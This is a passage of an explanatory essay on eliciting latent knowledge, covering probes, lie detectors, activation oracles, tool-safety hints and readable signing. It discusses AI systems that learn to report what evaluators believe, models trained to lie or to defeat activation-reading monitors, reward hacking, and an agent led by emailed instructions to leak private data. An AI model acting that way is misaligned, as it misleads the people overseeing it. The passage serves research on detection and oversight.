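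Better data alone can't solve this problem, because the labels have to be in human terms. To label the hard cases, people would need to translate the new model into those terms, which is what the reporter was supposed to learn from the labels. Christiano and colleagues think people who studied the model for long enough, perhaps for years, might find the right translation and recognise it when everything made sense. They have no general account of how people would know the translation was right.

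*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) uses "ontology identification" for the part of the ELK problem in which the predictor simply reasons with an unfamiliar probabilistic model, which must be matched to the human one. An AI might think of atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast the future of a society without representing what individuals believe. The report's main concern is messier cases, in which the AI's concepts are neither more nor less detailed than ours and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. In 2021, it was unclear whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. Much of the rest might come from predictors that learn or pursue goals while making a prediction.

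A reporter trained on easy cases might still work in practice. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many optimists expect it to, or expect weaker AI systems, whose work people can check, to solve the problem before it becomes urgent. Today's language models use many human categories, which makes an extreme mismatch less likely for now. But the counterexamples show that good results on easy cases don't rule out a human simulator.

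### Penalties on the reporter

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center suspects that better data can't solve ELK and that training will have to "open up the black box". One way is to add a *regulariser*, a penalty for something other than wrong answers. If two reporters answer every training question equally well, training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity, though a natural choice, can favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason and the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model becomes more detailed. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many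 cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave. Those rules grow more slowly than the patterns, so the penalty selects the human simulator if the objects are big enough.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had already listed. The center then described new counterexamples to the main groups of proposals.

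One prize-winning strategy, from Sam Marks, was to require the reporter to be continuous, so that a small change in the world doesn't cause a sudden change in its answers. Imagine ten attempts to steal the diamond behind a screen. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt and half as long each time after that, so in the tenth it goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and a direct translator reports a theft in both. A human simulator reports a theft in the first nine but switches to "the diamond is safe" in the tenth. A penalty for sudden switches should therefore favour the direct translator.

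To apply the penalty, engineers need to measure how much the world has changed. The most straightforward way is to measure the change in the predictor's internal state. But suppose the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning. A direct translator has to switch its answer after this tiny change, so it gets the penalty. A human simulator may well change its answers more smoothly.

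Engineers could try to make the predictor store its beliefs in a more continuous form, but the center doubts that such a form always exists. It had not found a measure of continuity by which the direct translator reliably did better. The strategy might still help with predictors whose internal states change smoothly with the world.

### Interpretations that make the teacher right

One critic, who approaches ELK through mathematical logic, argues that even if engineers could guarantee that their reporter translates the predictor's internal state and never simulates a person, that wouldn't be enough.

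In logic, an interpretation assigns something to each word, and a sentence is true under that interpretation if those things are related as the sentence describes. The same sentences can usually be true under many interpretations. Training a translator amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's network that makes the teacher's answers true. The resulting interpretation could assign "diamond" to the part of the network that represents eggs, as long as the teacher's answers still came out true. If the teacher made a mistake, an interpretation that made the mistaken answer true would score better than the right one.

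More data or a penalty on complexity would each eliminate many accidental interpretations. The critic's harder case is a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then looks for an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. This is often possible, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language has an interpretation that makes them all true. Such a reporter would use the predictor's network only to fit answers it had already chosen, so we would learn nothing from them about what the predictor had computed.

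An interpretation of the refund agent could assign the meaning "the buyer has the money" to the agent's representation of the status "completed". This would repeat the mistake in the shop's bad definition of "Repaid".

The reporter in the harder case is close to a human simulator with an extra step, so a method that ruled out human simulators might rule it out too. The objection still shows that "translate honestly" isn't a complete instruction. Someone also has to specify which translation is intended, and the teacher's answers alone don't do that.

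The critic suggests training the reporter on the answers of experts who can read the network's internal workings, so that the right answer depends on those workings. These experts could also record when each concept first appears during training. Philosophers explain what "Neptune" refers to partly by how astronomers introduced the name, and a concept's history might also help to identify it. The proposal needs experts who can interpret much of the network, but researchers can do this only in part.

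The critic also thinks the reporter should describe what the predictor believes, even if the predictor is wrong, because finding out what is true is a different and much larger task.

### Truthful answers and honest ones

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) precisely define the difference between belief and truth in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a causal diagram showing how variables affect one another, what the agent observes, what it answers and what earns it a reward. The agent has its own version of this diagram, which may be wrong.

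Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y, and it answers y after observing o.

- The answer is *truthful* if Y really is y.
- The answer is *honest* if the agent's own model makes y at least as probable as every other value, given o.

An honest answer y satisfies Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every other possible value ŷ, where the probabilities come from the agent's model.

In one example, a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time about whether a player is offside. When the referee repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but untrue. Another referee has perfect assistants but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he ignores a correct call. His decision is also honest but untrue, but the cause is a bad model of the world rather than bad information.

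If the refund agent sees the same records for every refund, its honest answer is always "repaid", even for the 50 that failed, and no solution to ELK can change that. The definition also ignores how confident the agent is. An agent that thinks there is a 40% chance the money went to a stranger can honestly answer "repaid", although the shop would want to know about that risk. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models usually state facts rather than probabilities.

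If what the agent observes is enough to determine Y, and the agent is sufficiently capable, its best guess will always be right, so its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. (The proof covers almost all environments of a certain type, in which the agent's answer affects only its own reward.) This result suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers, but they can only reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true.

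### What the impossibility theorems establish

Friedl and colleagues model an evaluator who forms a best guess about Y and rewards the agent for giving the same answer. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always reports what the evaluator believes. This generalizes the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a program. They call an agent *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in each circumstance under consideration.

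The main example is an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict how the engineer would label it, and both policies would score perfectly in training. When the agent later sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the first policy answers "incorrect" and the second answers "correct".

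Theorem 5.1 shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and behaves as an evaluation simulator. For example, if the engineer regularly overlooks a certain kind of memory error, an agent that recognises both the error and the engineer's blind spot earns its reward by answering "correct". Random mistakes may do no harm, because the agent can't predict them and its best policy may still be to give the true answer.

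The same could happen with refunds if a buyer wrote that the account on file wasn't theirs, but staff judged the agent's report only by the ledger. The agent could work out that a stranger has the money and that staff will expect the report to say "repaid". If its reward depends only on agreeing with staff, it gets the most reward by reporting "repaid".

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the most likely true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Both lead to the same best policies throughout training, so training could produce an agent with either goal, but the goals conflict where the evaluator is wrong.

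The theorem shows that developers who select agents only by how they behave can't be sure of getting an honest one, even if all their feedback is correct. It doesn't show that they will get a dishonest one, or how likely that is.

The theorem also depends on the condition of indifference, which is that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any of the successful agents. Real training methods favour some functions over others. Gradient descent, for example, tends to find simpler functions first. If answering honestly were simpler than modelling the evaluator, training on behaviour might produce an honest agent nearly every time. The theorem can't rule this out because it assumes indifference. Given that assumption, the proof mostly has to show that an evaluation simulator is one of the successful agents. The theorem therefore makes the earlier argument about direct translators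 and human simulators precise, but gives little new reason to think that human simulators are common.

Theorem 5.1 is more worrying in practice because its conclusion covers every robustly capable agent and human evaluators make predictable mistakes. However, it applies to agents that maximise their reward perfectly, which real agents don't do.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Developers might get better results from flawed feedback if they told the model how the feedback was flawed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When people later use the model, they tell it that a much better evaluator will judge its answer.

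In one experiment, a small language model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. A description gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a number, s. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. The researchers trained it with values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, then tested it with s = 0. Its answers were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for a model that had the same training without descriptions. The 73.8% is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in three.

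In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels that described the slant. When they asked it for unbiased articles, it was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without the labels. Before training on the slanted articles, the model was even-handed in 82.0% of cases.

The addition experiment is an easy test of the idea. Whenever s was below 1, the model already earned more for contradicting a wrong user, so it only had to extend a pattern from its training to s = 0. The researchers also knew the right answer to every sum, which they needed to calculate the rewards, whereas nobody knows the right answer in the cases that motivate ELK.

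The Alignment Research Center had discussed a similar idea in its prize results. Engineers would label each training answer with how careful the evaluator was, then ask the model for the answers of an extremely careful evaluator. The Center objected that a model might learn to predict what the real labelling process would produce for each label. That process never produced the label "perfect evaluator", so training wouldn't determine how the model should respond to it. Six good runs out of nine are encouraging for such a simple method, but they don't resolve this objection.

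### When people and the system have different variables

Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that people and the agent use the same variables, so a question such as "Is the code correct?" refers to the same thing in both models. ELK would remain unsolved even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true and capable systems reliably shared our categories, because an agent that has all our concepts can still learn to simulate its evaluator.

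Without the assumption, even the goal is hard to define. An honest answer is the value of Y to which the agent's model assigns the highest probability, but the model may not contain Y. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, and leave the question open.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and these people ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI should say yes if a virus made the guests ill, because the virus is the real cause of the pattern that people use the word "miasma" to explain. If a poisoner made them ill, it should say no. This seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what the people were using the word for, which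 the definition of honesty doesn't cover.

Sometimes the system's categories are finer than ours. The critic who raised the objection about interpretations imagines people in 1763 guarding a lump of jade. They don't know that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, or that jadeite is the one they would come to value. If a chemical process turns their jadeite into nephrite, "Yes, the jade is still there" is honest and true but leaves out the change that matters. The critic wants the reporter to warn people that its answer omits something they can't yet understand.

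Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents doesn't assume shared variables, but it requires a natural latent to be recoverable from either of two observations alone. If the observations in the SmartVault are pictures from two cameras, each picture would have to be enough to show whether the diamond was there. A picture from a camera that a thief has fooled isn't enough, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the thefts for which people need a reporter.

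The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a way to avoid translating concepts. Engineers would use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera. For each new plan, they would check whether the predictor expects the diamond to appear for the same reason. If the picture would instead come from a screen in front of the camera, the reason has changed, and people can reject the plan without knowing how the predictor represents diamonds or screens.

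Someone still has to choose which regularity to explain. If the shop asks why the bank reports a refund as settled, the 20 payments to strangers will look normal, because the bank settled them for the usual reason. To catch them, the shop would have to examine something that normally depends on the buyer being paid, such as the buyer not writing to ask where the money is.

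## Experiments on reading out what a model knows

The refund shop can't easily test whether its agent's internal calculations distinguish buyers who have their money from those who don't, because the shop doesn't know which buyers are which. Researchers instead build cases in which they know the outcome but the visible record is misleading, then check whether a method can recover the outcome from the model's internal calculations.

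### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model, each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Together they encode what the model has computed so far, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

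A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one fact from a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. To build one, the shop could record the agent's activations during refunds that staff had checked with the buyers, label each refund "repaid" or "not repaid", and find the weights that best separate the two groups.

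A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of patterns without labels, perhaps 65,536 of them for a model like Llama-3-8B. It then rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of these patterns. Researchers look at the texts in which a pattern appears and try to say what it represents, which works only if they recognise the concept.

### When every sensor agrees

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into thousands of short computer programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then three sensors report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and a printed description of the contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three sensors still indicate that it is there. A rock of the same hardness remains in the vault,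 and altered code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and print the word "Diamond".

The researchers trained a model to predict the sensors' readings. Its training data included 5,000 simple programs, in which the sensors were always right, and 20,000 harder ones, 10% of which fooled every sensor. The task was to tell real diamonds from fake ones without seeing the true answer for any hard program.

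They built three more tests on the same plan. One consists of stories about an AI that has to earn a profit and may forge the bank's website instead. Another is about whether a program that passes all its test cases is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first will pass if the test cases are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The last is about whether a text meets a condition, when the sensors check for changes that other conditions can also cause. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

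As baselines, Roger and colleagues trained one detector only on the simple cases and another to predict the sensor readings in all cases. One way to improve on these is to use cases where the sensors disagree. If one sensor indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something like tampering has probably happened. Researchers can train a probe to recognize such cases from the model's internal activations, then apply it to cases where all the sensors agree.

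This method did best on the stories but was far from perfect, while a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect. The method also beat the baselines on the texts. Four methods beat the baselines on the diamonds, but the researchers describe those four as close to the best possible result in one place and as not close in another. No method did much better than the baselines on the programs, where the models were poor at predicting both the test results and the true answer.

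In the shop, the ledger and the bank disagree about the 30 bounced refunds, but both wrongly show the 20 payments to strangers as correct. A probe trained on the bounced refunds would detect the payments to strangers only if the agent represented the two kinds of failure similarly. There is little reason to expect this, since one involves a closed account and the other the wrong person. Such a probe is more likely to work on the vault programs, where a failed attempt to fool all the sensors resembles a successful one.

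### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied models whose own answers are sometimes misleading. They trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition questions, for instance, a model accepts a sum for Bob only if the first digit is one too high, so it calls 45 + 32 = 87 true and 45 + 32 = 77 false.

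For Alice's questions, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to read either one. The researchers then applied the probes to Bob's questions, where the two answers differ. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between a baseline that followed Bob's mistakes and a probe that read the right answers for Alice.

In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap. The gap is measured in AUROC, the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The gap ran from the baseline's average of 0.53 to 0.87, so the best probe scored just under 0.79.

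Mallen and colleagues also tested a form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded what was normal inside the model for Alice's easy questions and measured how far other cases departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But Bob's name appeared only in the setting where the model was untruthful, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would also flag a harmless change of name.

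These results are encouraging for the direct translator, since the probes mostly didn't follow the model's output, though they could have. However, the models already had much of the knowledge before the researchers taught them the mistakes, and that training usually changed the weights only slightly. The training may have left the right answer in place and added a late step that replaces it. The probes worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones, which fits this explanation. A model that learned from the start to say what its evaluators believe might be organised differently.

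### Whether a probe finds belief

A probe can give the right answers without reading what the model believes. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made this criticism in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* (2023). They found that probes that separated true statements from false ones did badly on simple variations, such as the same kinds of statement with "not" added. They conclude that these probes hadn't found beliefs in the models, and they consider it an open question whether language models have any.

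Part of their argument concerns contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to find a property without labels. If the probe gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the statement's negation about 0.1. Truth fits this pattern, but so does "most people believe this". The method cannot distinguish between the two, so it could find a human simulator as easily as a direct translator.

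The experiments with Alice and Bob answer some of this criticism. They show that labelled probes can match the truth when the model's output doesn't, which a probe that only detected what the model will say couldn't do. But they support the critics on contrast-consistent search, which recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended. Mallen and colleagues also found that some probes with random weights did reasonably well once labels were used to decide which end of the scale meant "true". A good score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything in particular.

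Another reply is that a probe can be useful without reading a model's beliefs. Mallen and colleagues point out that it only needs to make different mistakes from the sources people already have. Suppose the shop's staff miss 20 bad refunds and a probe misses 40% of bad refunds at random. Using both would leave about 8 undetected. But if the probe has learned to predict what staff will believe, it will miss the same 20, and the shop will be more confident without catching any more bad refunds.

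### Models trained to lie

Also, the models used to test lie detectors may not be lying. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may just learn to produce the words. It isn't lying in either case, so a detector that finds no lie may be right. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

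They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Each writes out its reasoning, and the researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. One model secretly believes that the user is a woman. It answers direct questions about the user's gender by saying it has no information, but it uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French. The models based on the newer Qwen used the hidden gender in 78% of such indirect tests, even though their training hadn't included tests of this kind.

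The researchers compared four lie detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie about trivia. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Told to lie by a prompt | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
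| Probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model that reads the written reasoning | not compared here | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage because the researchers had used the written reasoning to check that the models held the belief. The first probe's drop is partly due to its threshold for classifying an answer as a lie. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so it often scored lies higher than honest answers, even though its yes-or-no classifications were little better than guesses.

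The training seems to cause the "did you lie?" probe's poor performance. When Cooney and colleagues instead used a prompt to produce the same deception about gender, this probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The other probe and the classifier did poorly even with the prompt, so they may fail on this kind of lie however it is produced.

When 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Nobody has shown whether this also holds for models that learned to lie in training.

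Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they can contribute to a wider investigation, from a strong hope, that they can justify claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. They also point out that testing the strong hope is circular, because researchers must establish what the model believes before they can label an answer as a lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method has already detected.

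### Changing the answer

Some methods try to get the model to give the right answer itself. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns that may carry the right answer to a question. It tests each pattern by adding a little of it to the model's activations, and keeps the pattern if this makes the right answer more likely. It then adds more of the kept patterns and looks at the model's output. Testing each pattern first is meant to address the worry that a probe finds only a correlation.

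They tested this on Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, using factual questions, quirky models and 400 scenarios about deception. Across the six combinations they report, the method was right 83.4% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for contrast-consistent search and 68.4% for an ordinary probe. Their summary gives 84.7%, 78.5% and 75.6%, which don't match their detailed results. They also say the method cuts false positives by 34% relative to a probe, but a fall from 28.4% to 12.7% is a 55% cut.

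A more serious problem is that the procedure uses the right answer as an input. It looks for patterns that make this answer more likely and then adds them, so it isn't surprising that the model often gives that answer. If someone supplied a wrong answer, the procedure would find patterns that favour that answer instead.

The definition of latent knowledge in *MechELK* has a similar weakness. It requires only that some weighting of the activations gives the right answer the highest score. With four possible answers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, such a weighting will almost always exist for any of the four. The results may show that the method is good at steering a model, but they are weak evidence of what the model knew. The shop would have to identify the 50 bad refunds before it could use the method on them.

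Evaluation-conditioned training also changes the answer, but through training rather than by reading activations. Harris and colleagues included a control in which the descriptions of the evaluator didn't match the feedback. In the addition task, models trained with mismatched descriptions accepted 47.6% of users' wrong answers, about the same as models trained without descriptions, while correct descriptions reduced this to 21.6%. The improvement therefore came from the content of the descriptions. A 7-billion-parameter model can presumably add one-digit numbers, yet before this training it accepted 47.4% of the wrong answers, so the method seems to bring out knowledge that the model wasn't using.

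### Turning activations into English

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in English. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will interpret. It then trains on about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

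The researchers then tested the oracles on models with hidden information. In a set-up from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. The word isn't in the prompt or the training data. Across 20 such models based on Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a test with hidden instructions, using Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were 59% and 52%.

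The oracle is wrong 79% of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when it has little evidence, because its training didn't teach it to express doubt. They also found that prompting a model, without reading its activations, worked well for detecting made-up facts.

Oracles may also fail in a less obvious way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answer from that text. An oracle for the refund agent might recover the words "status: completed" and report that the buyer has been repaid, but that report would add no information beyond what is in the ledger.

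Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with facts about 100 invented people, which the models had learned in training. The prompt contained only a person's name, so reconstructing it couldn't reveal facts such as their favourite food. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. This suggests that oracles can sometimes read more than the prompt, but not reliably.

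Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. They use two copies of a model. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a description in English, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

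as small as possible, where the bars measure the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be further off.

The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They supported these findings with other methods. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later applied the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, and recovered the secret word from most of the models that hide one. This version did less well than the best existing methods at detecting models whose narrow training had made them misbehave more widely.

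The distance formula doesn't require the description to be true, or to mean to us what it means to the reconstructor, so the two copies could develop a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to train both copies first on summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text. This makes them more likely to use English in the ordinary way, at least initially. But the descriptions still contain false claims about what the model has read, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training doesn't make these errors less frequent. For example, a description of the refund agent's activations might mention a bank confirmation that never arrived.

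### Use in practice

Laboratories have begun to rely on such readings, but not on them alone. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that turning internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. His team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. One reason to use them is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes detectors that depend on that reasoning less useful.

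Probes also need little enough compute to run while an agent works. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism applies to the title, because a signal can accompany reward hacking without being the model's knowledge of it. This distinction may not matter to a shop that only wants to know which refunds to check.

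It matters more if training rewards a model for hiding the signal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that its makers trained to defeat their own method of reading activations. They recommend using the method alongside other checks. The shop would have to be similarly careful about rewarding its agent for passing a probe, since the agent could learn to change its activations without changing the refunds.

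### Concepts that people and models already share

Nearly all these experiments test knowledge that people can state in a few words and that the models had probably learned from human text or code.

| Experiment | What the method had to recover | Evidence that the model had the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues | Whether the diamond is in the list, or the profit in the bank | With true labels, probes did well on both, but poorly on whether a program is correct |
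| Mallen and colleagues | The right answer to a sum or a factual question | With true labels, a probe recovered 98% of the gap |
| Cooney and colleagues | Whether the model is lying, for example about the user's gender | The model's written reasoning states the belief |
| Park and colleagues | The right answer to a factual question | Weak, because the method receives the answer |
| Karvonen and colleagues | A secret word, a hidden instruction or a personal detail | The model's hints and other behaviour depend on it |
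| Harris and colleagues | Whether a one-digit sum is right | Presumed, since a model of this size can add one-digit numbers |

The experiments therefore provide little evidence about ontology mismatch. When a probe trained on true labels succeeds, the model contains something that corresponds closely to the human concept, and the remaining problem is to find it with worse labels. If the concept is missing or spread across many unfamiliar ones, a simple probe may have nothing to find. A failed probe also wouldn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or held it in another form.

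To test mismatch, researchers would need a capable model that didn't learn its categories from people and an outcome they could check independently. AlphaZero meets the first condition, and simulated worlds such as the Game of Life could meet the second. Researchers could then probe a model that had learned only about individual cells for facts about large moving objects.

Methods that produce English are also limited because they have to express unfamiliar concepts in familiar words. In the example of the guards who don't know that jade is two minerals, a description might say "jade" for both minerals. The reconstructor could then fail to rebuild the part of the activation that distinguishes them. People could take a large reconstruction error as a sign that the description left something out, but they couldn't tell from the error what was missing or whether they would care about it.

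## Written mappings for agents at work

A team that can't read its agent's activations can still write down what the agent's actions count as and apply that mapping with ordinary software. Engineers already write such mappings, from simple yes-or-no labels on tools to elaborate lists of everything that must be true before an agent may declare a task finished. Writing a mapping doesn't require solving ELK, but someone has to describe the right outcome, and other people have to decide whether to trust the description.

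### Labels on tools

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the application that connects an agent to them. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description for the model to read and the format of the inputs. It can also supply annotations, which include four labels that the standard calls hints:

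| Hint | What "true" means | Value if missing | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the request for confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | true | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

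The maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the defaults for missing hints are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may do damage. In practice, many servers supply no hints, and some clients ignore these defaults.

For the shop's payment function, idempotentHint should be false. If the connection drops before the function returns and the agent calls it again, the customer might be paid twice and receive $80. The right value for destructiveHint is less clear. A payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so an honest developer could choose "false", even though the shop may never recover money sent to a stranger. None of the hints covers who receives the money.

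The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (28 July 2026), makes annotations optional and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked how a client could use a hint "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for C# programmers, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's view, since it advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

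A server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would remove the check that might have stopped the deletion. The maintainers therefore distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced. If the shop gives a tool a database account without write permission, the tool can't change the database, whatever its label.

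Labels that are accurate for each tool can also miss a danger that comes from combining tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out. A stranger could email instructions to such an agent, which might follow them and send the stranger the private data. The refund agent has all three abilities because it reads customers' emails, looks up their bank details and writes replies.

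The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a server declare the format of a tool's results, which the server must then follow. A client can check that the payment function returned one of the permitted status words, but this doesn't show that the status is true. An interest group in the MCP project is considering whether results should have annotations too. Such an annotation could indicate that a payment was accepted but not yet settled, which a fixed label on the payment function can't do.

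### From call data to a sentence

A hint describes a tool in general, but a person who approves a payment needs to know what that payment will do. Developers on Ethereum have started to write mappings for this purpose. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. People change it by signing transactions with a secret key, which they keep in a program or device called a wallet. Many transactions call a *smart contract*, a program stored on the blockchain. The wallet receives such a call as a long string of digits and letters. Approving it without being able to read it is called *blind signing*.

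*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard file, called a descriptor, that a wallet can use to turn these calls into readable text. The standard is still a draft, but an Ethereum working group launched a public registry of descriptors in May 2026, as announced in *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026).

Suppose the shop pays refunds in a digital token that is worth $1 and has six decimal places. To send $40, it calls the token's contract with the function code a9059cbb, the recipient's address and the number 40000000. The wallet uses the descriptor as follows:

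1. It checks that the descriptor lists this contract's address on this blockchain. If not, the wallet must not use the descriptor.
2. It finds the descriptor's entry for "transfer(address to,uint256 value)". It removes the names "to" and "value" and calculates a short code from the rest. The result is a9059cbb, which matches the call.
3. It reads the recipient and the amount from the remaining data.
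4. It looks up the token's symbol and number of decimal places, turns 40000000 into 40, and replaces the address with a name if it has a trusted source for one.
5. It puts the results into the descriptor's template, "Send {value} to {to}".

The person approving the refund might then see "Send 40 USDC to maria.eth". If the wallet can't fill in part of the template, it has to show the word "Send" and list the details separately.

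This maps a low-level action to a description that people understand, but the description is limited. For order 18, the wallet would correctly show that $40 was going to a certain address. The descriptor contains nothing about who bought the kettle, so it can't reveal that the address belongs to a stranger.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a transaction that Bybit's staff had approved. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the theft worked.

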